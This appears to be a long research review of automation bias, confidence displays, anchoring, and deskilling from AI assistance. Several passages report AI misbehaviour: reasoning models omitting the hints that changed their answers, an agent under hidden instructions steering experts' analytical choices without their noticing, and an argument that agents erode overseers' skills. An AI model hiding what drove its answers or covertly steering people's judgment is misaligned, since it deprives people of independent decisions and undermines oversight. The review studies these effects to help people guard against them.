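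*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of automation bias published between January 2015 and April 2025. Chatbots that can write a fluent rationale for almost anything became widely available only late in that period, at the end of 2022. Older results, such as those for highlighted words, may therefore not apply to a persuasive paragraph.

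### What a confidence figure means

A confidence figure is an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. It is *calibrated* if it matches how often answers given that figure are right. Suppose an AI gives 90 percent confidence for 100 answers and 60 percent for another 100. If its figures are calibrated, about 90 of the first 100 answers and 60 of the second 100 will be right.

Now suppose a person working alone gets 75 percent of both groups right:

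| What the person does | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Accepts every AI answer | 90 + 60 = 150 |
| Answers everything alone | 75 + 75 = 150 |
| Accepts the AI's high-confidence answers and does the rest alone | 90 + 75 = 165 |

The confidence figures let the person combine their own strengths with the AI's. But if only 70 of the answers given with 90 percent confidence were right, this method would give 70 + 75 = 145 right answers, fewer than the person would get alone. It would also fail if the questions that were hard for the AI were just as hard for the person.

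To be useful, confidence figures must be calibrated and also separate likely errors from likely successes. If an AI is right 75 percent of the time and gives every answer 75 percent confidence, its figures are perfectly calibrated but don't show which answers to check. The AI that Bansal and colleagues used for reviews separated the two well. On each review task, it was wrong on only 1 of the 25 reviews with the highest confidence and on 7 of the 25 with the lowest.

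Even accurate confidence figures describe groups of cases, so someone can sensibly accept an answer rated at 90 percent confidence and still be wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging the strategy behind it. A manager who blames a reviewer for every wrong answer they accepted is judging only outcomes. To judge the strategy, the manager would have to consider what the reviewer could have known at the time.

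### Numbers, hedged wording and highlighted passages

The simplest way to show confidence is to state a number. In an earlier experiment, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with predictions alone. But Cohen and colleagues found that probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy on the visual puzzles, and students who saw them on the LSAT questions did slightly worse than students who saw only the AI's answer. One likely reason is that the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers, so students could not use the probabilities to spot those errors.

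Software can also use the number to decide who handles a case. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5 percent instead of 60.5 percent if the software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and used the person's answer otherwise. They used answers they had already collected and did not test the method on new people. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a similar tool in use, which estimates each submission's chance of advancing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review".

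*Hedged wording* expresses doubt with ordinary words such as "probably" or "might". In an early experiment on how people respond to it, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

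The experimenters had written those hedges, but real systems have to put hedges in the right places themselves. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) compared models' hedges with a collection of phrases that people had rated for how much confidence they expressed. Most models' wording was an unreliable guide to whether their answers were right, but carefully designed instructions made it much more reliable.

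*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes related research showing that models use few hedges because they tend toward a helpful, decisive tone. In one 2023 study, models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were. Newer models may do better, so designers should test how the model they plan to use expresses confidence.

*Highlighted passages* show which parts of an answer are uncertain. A single figure such as "80 percent confident" is of little use for a ten-page report, where most sentences may be right and one badly wrong. *U-Lens* (2026) divides handling uncertainty in a long answer into three tasks: finding the uncertain parts, judging them and deciding what to do about them. Highlighting directly helps with the first, but the reader still has to do the other two.

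Bo and colleagues (2025), as described by Marusich and colleagues, tested several ways to prevent overreliance, including highlighting uncertain text. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the AI appropriately. The other methods could reduce overreliance, but people took longer to decide. Highlighting may also lead people to read only the marked passages, much as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study looked mostly at the places the AI reviewer had flagged.

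### Stated reasons and actual causes

A language model can give a plausible reason for an answer that depended on something else, much as a manager might choose a candidate because they went to the same school and then cite the candidate's experience as the reason. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what led to the answer.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer is to change the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be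 different now. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) still describes models' written reasoning as unfaithful to the computation behind it.

Some explanations come from measuring the model instead of asking it. For their visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also made heatmaps by covering small squares of the image one at a time and recording how much the model's score for its answer changed. The heatmaps show which areas affected the score, but not why. They did not help people solve the puzzles any better than the AI's answer alone did.

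How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the person needs to check. A student who wants the right answer to a logic question can use any valid argument, even if the model reached its answer some other way. But if a bank wants to know whether gender influenced a loan decision, a written rationale that never mentions gender is weak evidence that it didn't. The bank could instead submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's gender, and compare the results.

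### Choosing what to show

A designer can test whether a display helps by using cases with known answers and counting separately how often people accept right advice and how often they correct wrong advice. People can correct fewer AI errors without this showing in overall accuracy, as in the study by Shi and colleagues.

If a display makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often, its value depends on how much harm the mistakes do. In fraud detection, following too many warnings may only lead to some unnecessary investigations, whereas a funder that follows too many recommendations to reject may lose its best projects.

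| Choice | When it makes sense | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | People can judge the case from other evidence, and nothing the AI could add would be easy to check | People accept wrong recommendations about as often as right ones |
| Written reasons | The reader can quickly test them against material on the same screen | People accept more wrong recommendations than they did without the reasons |
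| Reasons for and against | Several answers are plausible and the reader can weigh them | People reject right recommendations more often and correct no more of the wrong ones |
| List of requirements and assumptions | The answer depends on choices the user can recognize | People trust a check mark without looking at the evidence behind it |
| Stated number | Past cases show that it is calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones | Answers with "90 percent" confidence are right much less often, or nearly every answer gets the same number |
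| Hedged wording | The answer is short and the system hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong | Hedged answers are right as often as unhedged ones |
| Highlighted passages | The answer is long and its errors are in particular places | Errors are as common in the unmarked text, or people stop reading it |

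## Keeping the person's judgment independent

Many decisions at work have no single right answer. Two competent analysts can measure a farm's productivity in different ways, and two good managers can disagree about which project to fund. The choice depends on the experience and values of whoever makes it, which is often why an organization gives it to a person. If that person just adopts the AI's preference, a reviewer checking for errors will find none, because neither option is wrong.

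### Anchoring and framing

People's judgments tend to stay close to the first number or proposal they encounter, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and professional experience does not prevent it. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced the sentences they chose. In another, researchers changed the prices on property listings, which influenced real estate agents as strongly as it did undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and the neighborhood.

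An AI's suggestions can also affect which questions a person thinks about. A scientist who asks an AI to comment on a grant proposal may reject every change it suggests, but still spend the afternoon on the weaknesses it picked out and never look for others. Requarth points out that noticing a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing a shift in one's own view of the problem.

Warnings may do little to keep people's judgment independent. In one experiment Requarth cites, people wrote essays on contested issues, such as the death penalty, while software offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the suggestions, and most people did not notice. Warning them beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not reverse it.

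### An agent with a randomly chosen preference

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand over their work to agents still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) with 50 people who practice causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyze data for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend its advisory program for members to all farms or end it.

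According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted the program to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. To find out whether it did, the analysts had to make four choices. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, all of them defensible:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating cost |
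| How to compare farms | Compare how their results changed over time | Compare their results directly and adjust for other differences between them |
| Which farms the estimate covers | Those enrolled in the program | All members of the cooperative |
| How much each farm counts | Equally | In proportion to its production |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the flips. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

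The coin flips make it possible to measure the agent's influence without a right answer. If the agent had no influence, analysts would choose its option 50 percent of the time. They chose it 86 percent of the time and the alternative 14 percent of the time. On average, then, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative.

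On 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated a preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. IT之家 reports that the agent's influence did not reliably vary with analysts' research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI.

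### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts recommended a policy 17 percentage points more often when the agent favored it, with a *p*-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5 percent, so the trial does not establish that the effect is real. The trial also had less data on this question, since each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation.

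However, the earlier decisions had already largely settled the recommendation. Each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026). Suppose one analyst's choices give an estimate of 6 percent and another's give 2 percent. The first will recommend extending the program and the second will recommend ending it, though both are following their own figures correctly.

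Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether each analyst had recommended extending or ending the program, using only the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent figure. Still, it suggests that reserving the final decision for a person does little to protect their judgment if an agent has shaped every step before it.

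### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any of their answers. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent's views had been assigned, and that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

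Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts repeated the agent's argument because it persuaded them or because they just went along with it. But if the coin had landed the other way, most of them would have defended the other option. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, so most analysts heard a good case for only one side.

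This makes written justifications poor evidence of independent judgment. A manager who reads a well-argued report cannot tell whether the analyst compared two options or heard about only one.

### How far the result applies

An ordinary agent may argue less consistently for one side than an agent with hidden instructions to do so. The trial also used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which gives less assurance than earlier registration that they did not adjust the plan to fit the results.

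An agent without hidden instructions is not neutral either. When the researchers ran one on the same task, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. This pattern reflects the agent's preferences rather than chance, and an analyst would have no particular reason to notice it.

Advice from an AI does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a charity that fights malaria. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave, possibly because people have firmer views about giving away their own money than about how to weight farms in a calculation.

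The agent also made the analysts' work better. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports serious flaws in the method or code of 55 percent of the analyses done without AI (about 6 of 11) and 6 percent of those done with it (3 of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. According to 新智元, the 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or care. But the gap in quality is large enough that telling analysts to work alone to protect their independence would sacrifice a lot of quality.

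### False consensus

Organizations often ask several people to approve important work because people judging independently are unlikely to all make the same mistake. This protection weakens if the reviewers all consult the same AI.

Suppose five analysts in different offices each have to choose between the two measures of productivity. If they work independently and are equally likely to choose either, all five will agree about 6 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). If they all use an agent with the same preference, and each has an 86 percent chance of following it, all five will choose the agent's option about 47 percent of the time (0.86⁵). A director who receives five matching reports may conclude that the evidence clearly favors one measure, when the reports mostly reflect the agent's preference. The 86 percent comes from an agent instructed to argue for one side, so an ordinary agent would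 probably produce less agreement.

IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that such a "false consensus" could arise if many teams use the same model. They also worry that people reviewing the safety of AI systems may use the kind of model they are reviewing.

Differences among users may not restore the variety. In one project, many research teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and a reanalysis found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their estimates differed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) used data from the same project and gave two AI agents a prior belief against immigration. Their average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. This is reassuring for anyone worried that agents will tailor results to their users' politics, but it also means that people with opposite views could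 receive nearly the same analysis and mistake this for independent confirmation.

An organization can preserve some independence by having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's view or one another's. KIberblick recommends also recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which the person examined. A director could then see whether five approvals came from five separate examinations.

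### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Asking people for their own answer first is one form of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt first impressions. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations did.

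It worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called *need for cognition*. But the designs that helped people perform better were not the ones they trusted and preferred. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarizes this research and notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Too much disruption can also increase mental effort and make performance worse.

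Annoyed users may find ways around the requirement. If an analyst has to type an opinion before the agent will reply, they can type "not sure" every time. To detect this, a designer can check whether people's first answers become shorter or more alike over the weeks.

Answering first also doesn't guarantee that people will keep their view, since Herdağdelen and colleagues' analysts often gave up a position they had already taken. But an analyst who has written down a first answer can see that they preferred yield per hectare at nine o'clock and yield per dollar at ten, and ask which argument changed their mind.

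### AI first or AI second

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the order of AI advice with seventy clinicians working on difficult diagnoses. Some used traditional resources, and others used a specially designed version of GPT. In the GPT group, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. The AI gave its opinion before the clinician did in one version and afterwards in the other.

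Everett and colleagues found that clinicians were 85 percent accurate when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent accurate when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75 percent for those using traditional resources. A three-point gap among so few clinicians is weak evidence that either order is better, but it does show that putting the AI second is not an easy way to improve accuracy.

This is consistent with the findings on anchoring. A diagnosis can be right or wrong, so being drawn toward the opinion of an AI that is usually right will often help. When a choice depends on values, the same pull gives the AI's preference more weight without making the decision more correct. Whether the AI gives its advice before or after the person forms a view therefore matters most for decisions based on values, which accuracy tests leave out.

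The summary may also be useful in other fields. It lists the disagreements, so a busy person can see where their own judgment could make a difference and doesn't have to reconsider the whole case.

### Arguments for both options

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but they did not test either proposal. When Bansal and colleagues showed reasons for two answers, people agreed with the AI less often without becoming significantly more accurate. For a choice with no right answer, reducing automatic agreement may be enough.

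An agent that presents both sides can still favor one by putting it first or giving it better arguments. A designer can test for the effect of order by swapping the options for half the users. If users choose whichever option comes first much more often, the order is influencing their choice.

Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to state each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also wants to know how the alternatives would change his conclusions, which an agent can work out quickly. Four decisions with two options each give 16 versions of the cooperative's analysis. If the program passes the board's threshold in all 16, the analyst's preferences hardly matter. If it passes in seven, the analyst should tell the board that the answer depends on how it defines success, instead of presenting a single estimate as the result.

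### Questions instead of answers

An AI can also ask questions that help people think and leave the answer to them. The Behavioural Insights Team, which studies how people make decisions, tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). It randomly assigned 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to four groups. One group had no AI, and another could choose to chat with one. The other two had to exchange at least one message with the AI before answering. In one of these groups the AI gave advice freely, while in the other it had instructions to encourage reflection without giving answers.

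The scenarios tested well-known errors of judgment. In three of them, the group whose AI gave advice made much smaller errors than the group without AI:

| What the researchers varied | Effect without AI | Effect with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people had already paid $300 or $30 for the worse of two meeting rooms | 29 points more kept the room after paying $300 | 16 points more |
| Whether the better of two routes had just made a taxi passenger miss a flight | 32 points more chose the worse route next time | 10 points more |
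| Whether people first compared the number of babies born each day in the United States with 100 or 50,000 | The median estimate was 24,000 higher after seeing 50,000 | 2,000 higher |

The AI that asked questions did not significantly reduce the first error, and it reduced the second significantly less than the AI that gave advice did. If a problem has a better answer and the AI can identify it, telling people the answer is more effective than asking them questions.

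Advice made a fourth error worse. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive one that included the print edition. Half of them also saw a *decoy*, a print-only subscription at the higher price, which makes the combined subscription look like a bargain. The decoy had this effect on the group whose AI gave advice, but not on the group without AI. In the researchers' own trials, the AI correctly identified the decoy, then recommended the combined subscription because it was better than the decoy.

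The AI that asked questions had a clearer effect on how people judged two moral dilemmas. People judged whether it was acceptable to save five people from a runaway train by switching it to a track where it would kill one person, and whether it was acceptable to save them by pushing a man in front of it. Among people who saw the switching case first, those with the questioning AI judged the two cases more alike. BIT thinks the questions may have made them consider the similarities. But some moral theories treat the two cases differently, so greater consistency is not necessarily an improvement. Questions can steer people's judgment too, by drawing attention to some features of a problem.

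Both groups that had to use the AI took a median of almost 10 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the group without it. In the group without AI, 94 percent of people finished, compared with 70 percent of those who got advice and 65 percent of those who got questions. Since the people who gave up differed from those who stayed, the comparisons between groups are less reliable than they would normally be with random assignment. The benefits also disappeared when the AI was taken away, and all the groups did equally well on two similar problems without it.

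### An AI that stays silent until it finds a problem

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tried to avoid these drawbacks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the first version of Penda's AI assistant, which gave feedback on a visit when the clinician asked for it. Clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda then rebuilt it as a "safety net" that runs in the background and checks the record at certain points, such as after the clinician enters symptoms or examination results. It interrupts the clinician only when it finds a possible problem.

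This design has the clinician go first without adding a step, because they have to write the record anyway. Unlike assistance on request, it can also help clinicians who don't realize they need help.

Clinicians may assume that everything is fine when the AI flags nothing, as some pilots did with early autopilots. Suppose that 10 of every 100 visits contain an error, and that clinicians who check their own work catch five of those errors. If they stop checking because they trust the AI, patients are still better off if the AI catches seven errors, because three remain instead of five, but they are worse off if it catches only four, because six remain. An organization therefore needs to know how many errors its clinicians caught before it introduced the AI, as well as how many the AI catches.

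A silent assistant is harder to design for choices with no right answer, because it has no error to detect. It could instead interrupt when a conclusion depends on a choice the person hasn't mentioned. The cooperative's analyst might see a message that the program passes the threshold only if large farms are given more weight.

### When it makes sense to defer

Following an AI's judgment is sometimes sensible. In research cited by epocrates, a medical reference service, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent for its diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76 percent. These physicians would have scored higher if they had trusted the model more.

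Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person 75 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Only the AI is right in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5 percent of cases, and only the person is right in 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5 percent. A person who always insists on their own answer when the two disagree will therefore be wrong three times out of four.

These averages can hide cases where the person judges better. Requarth describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer's help. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the computer. Someone who defers to an AI because of its overall record should check how well it does on the kind of case they are deciding.

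The calculation also works only for questions that have a right answer. Nobody can measure how often an AI is right about whether large farms should count for more than small ones. A person might still follow its suggestion, as they might follow a knowledgeable colleague's, but they should be able to name the alternative and say whose preference they are adopting.

KIberblick advises teams to decide which choices need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for them. The cooperative's board could leave the statistical comparison to an analyst and an agent, who can test which method suits the data. The board should decide for itself whether productivity means more crops per hectare or more crops per dollar, ideally before anyone opens the agent, because the answer depends on what its members want from their farms.

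## Keeping the skill to check

The cooperative's board can decide what productivity means without knowing how to program, but someone has to notice if the agent's code calculates it wrongly. Regular use of AI may weaken people's ability to notice such errors. Experts who stop practicing may get worse, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, and beginners who have always had AI may never learn the skill. Experts may need only a refresher, but these beginners would need full training, so evidence about one group may not apply to the other.

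### Experienced doctors working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for *adenomas*, growths in the large intestine that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The centers then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

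In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An earlier experiment may help explain the drop. In it, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software was marking growths, perhaps because the doctors were waiting for the marks.

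The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and doctors who hurry find less, whatever their skill. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not fall. Budzyń and colleagues called the study "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters to the journal from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others.

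A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had AI, then fell to 36.3 percent afterward. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

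Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They measured unaided performance after the software had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish arrangement is closer to most workplaces, where AI is normally available every day. If it suddenly fails, a doctor has had no time to get used to working without it.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in unaided work. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the study covered a single center, developers of the software helped run it, and gains from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss.

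### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

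According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill a person most needs to check AI-written code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them that skill. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

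Scores within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39 percent | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35 percent | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24 percent | 31 minutes |
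| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86 percent | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68 percent | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65 percent | 22 minutes |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the people who asked for explanations may have been more interested or more able. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because users of agents spend less time working out what to ask.

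### When learners lose and when they gain

Later experiments have found similar losses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did a programming assignment with or without AI. Those with AI got better marks (89 percent compared with 69 percent) but did worse on two later quizzes. By the second quiz, 41 percent of them could not recall a single line of their code, compared with 4 percent of the others.

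*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested the same question using fraction problems. In one experiment, 349 people solved 11 problems with an AI assistant and then three without it, while 318 others solved all 14 alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that across that paper's trials, people who had used AI did worse once they lost it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes a trial of 120 people in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

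But students can also learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. The few who had AI do the writing got much higher marks for their first essay, but lost this advantage when they wrote another without AI.

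The instructions may explain much of the difference between this result and Shen and Tamkin's. The programmers had to finish as fast as they could and received the same pay whatever they learned. The undergraduates knew that their task was to learn, and most used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI. If AI saved them time on writing, they could spend more time reading. At work, people usually move on to the next task when AI saves them time, so the programmers' situation is probably more typical.

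Existing expertise may also affect how using AI changes people's skills. According to The Signal, a newsletter, David Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers access to AI for three months, then tested everyone without it. Lawyers who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher. The gain was larger for senior lawyers, at 0.45, while junior lawyers had more good results and more poor ones. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the researchers planned to train the lawyers to use the tool well, so the result may not apply to people who get the tool without training.

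Some beginners have done better on their own after learning with AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a randomized trial with about 100 law students, and those who used AI early on did better later without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on their own than those trained conventionally, but it looked back at the records of only six doctors. A mark on the screen shows trainees what a polyp looks like, but they still have to steer the camera and examine the growth, which leaves them much more to practice than someone whose program writes all the code.

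### Mitchell and colleagues' argument

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes over the searching, comparing and doubting by which people learn a subject. The user is left with a stream of approvals, which rewards quick judgments over careful ones. As a result, the user gets less practice at the task and develops a habit of not looking closely.

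Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also make the agents worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favor confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even harder to check. They present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened in any product.

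Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that users of a search engine only have to judge the pages it returns, while users of an agent have to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

Their argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from AI tools other than agents. The programmers used a chat assistant, and the Polish doctors used software that marked images. Neither study shows how quickly someone who supervises agents all day loses skill, or whether supervising reduces skill more than simply handing over the work.

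Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for both the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. Their position paper doesn't test any of these measures, but other researchers have tested some. The table also includes giving hints, a remedy from education research.

| Measure | What researchers know about it |
|---|---|
| People record their own view before seeing the AI's | This form of cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in experiments, but its effect on lasting skill is less clear |
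| The AI gives hints instead of answers | In a trial in high-school mathematics, a tutor designed this way largely avoided the harm done by an unrestricted chatbot |
| People regularly do the task without AI | Mitchell and colleagues and van de Sande and colleagues recommend it, but neither group tested it |
| People rotate between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Mitchell and colleagues propose it to prevent both fatigue and dependence, without a test |
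| People train on the kinds of error the AI makes | Mitchell and colleagues propose it, without a test |
| Managers plant known errors and give people who miss them a break or retraining | Planted errors can reveal inattention, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test whether the follow-up restores skill |

They also want organizations to drop targets that reward people for approving as much as possible. A reviewer with a daily quota has little reason to spend an hour practicing.

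### Practicing without AI

Scheduled practice need not take much time. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 reports a week, and AI saves 10 minutes on each. Checking four of them without AI adds 40 minutes, a tenth of the time saved. The reviewer can write down their findings and then turn the AI on, so the client still benefits from it and the reviewer learns what they missed. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor van de Sande and colleagues say how much practice is enough.

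The practice should cover whatever people need to catch errors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarizes research on pilots in which thinking skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures, were especially likely to fade without use. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that programmers should practice finding errors. The researchers expect remembering the exact wording of commands to matter less as AI writes more code.

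Asking people not to use AI may not be enough to keep them practicing without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. An organization that wants people to practice unaided may have to switch the software off.

Training on known failures works best with the organization's own cases. For example, the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied could ask new members to find the mistake in the analysis based on a single fly. This would also teach them what the automatic check misses.

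An interface can give users some practice in checking during ordinary work by asking them for a prediction or an explanation. Before running a changed program, a coding agent might ask, "What should this return if the list is empty?" If the result differs from the user's prediction, either the code or the user's understanding of it needs correcting. Users can more easily evade a request to explain the code by pasting in an explanation from another AI.

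Trattner has designed, but not yet run, an experiment on such interfaces for people who check factual claims. One version gives the AI's verdict first, while the other shows the evidence and asks for the person's judgment before revealing the verdict. Participants would later judge new claims without AI, and Trattner would compare them with people who had practiced alone and people who had not practiced.

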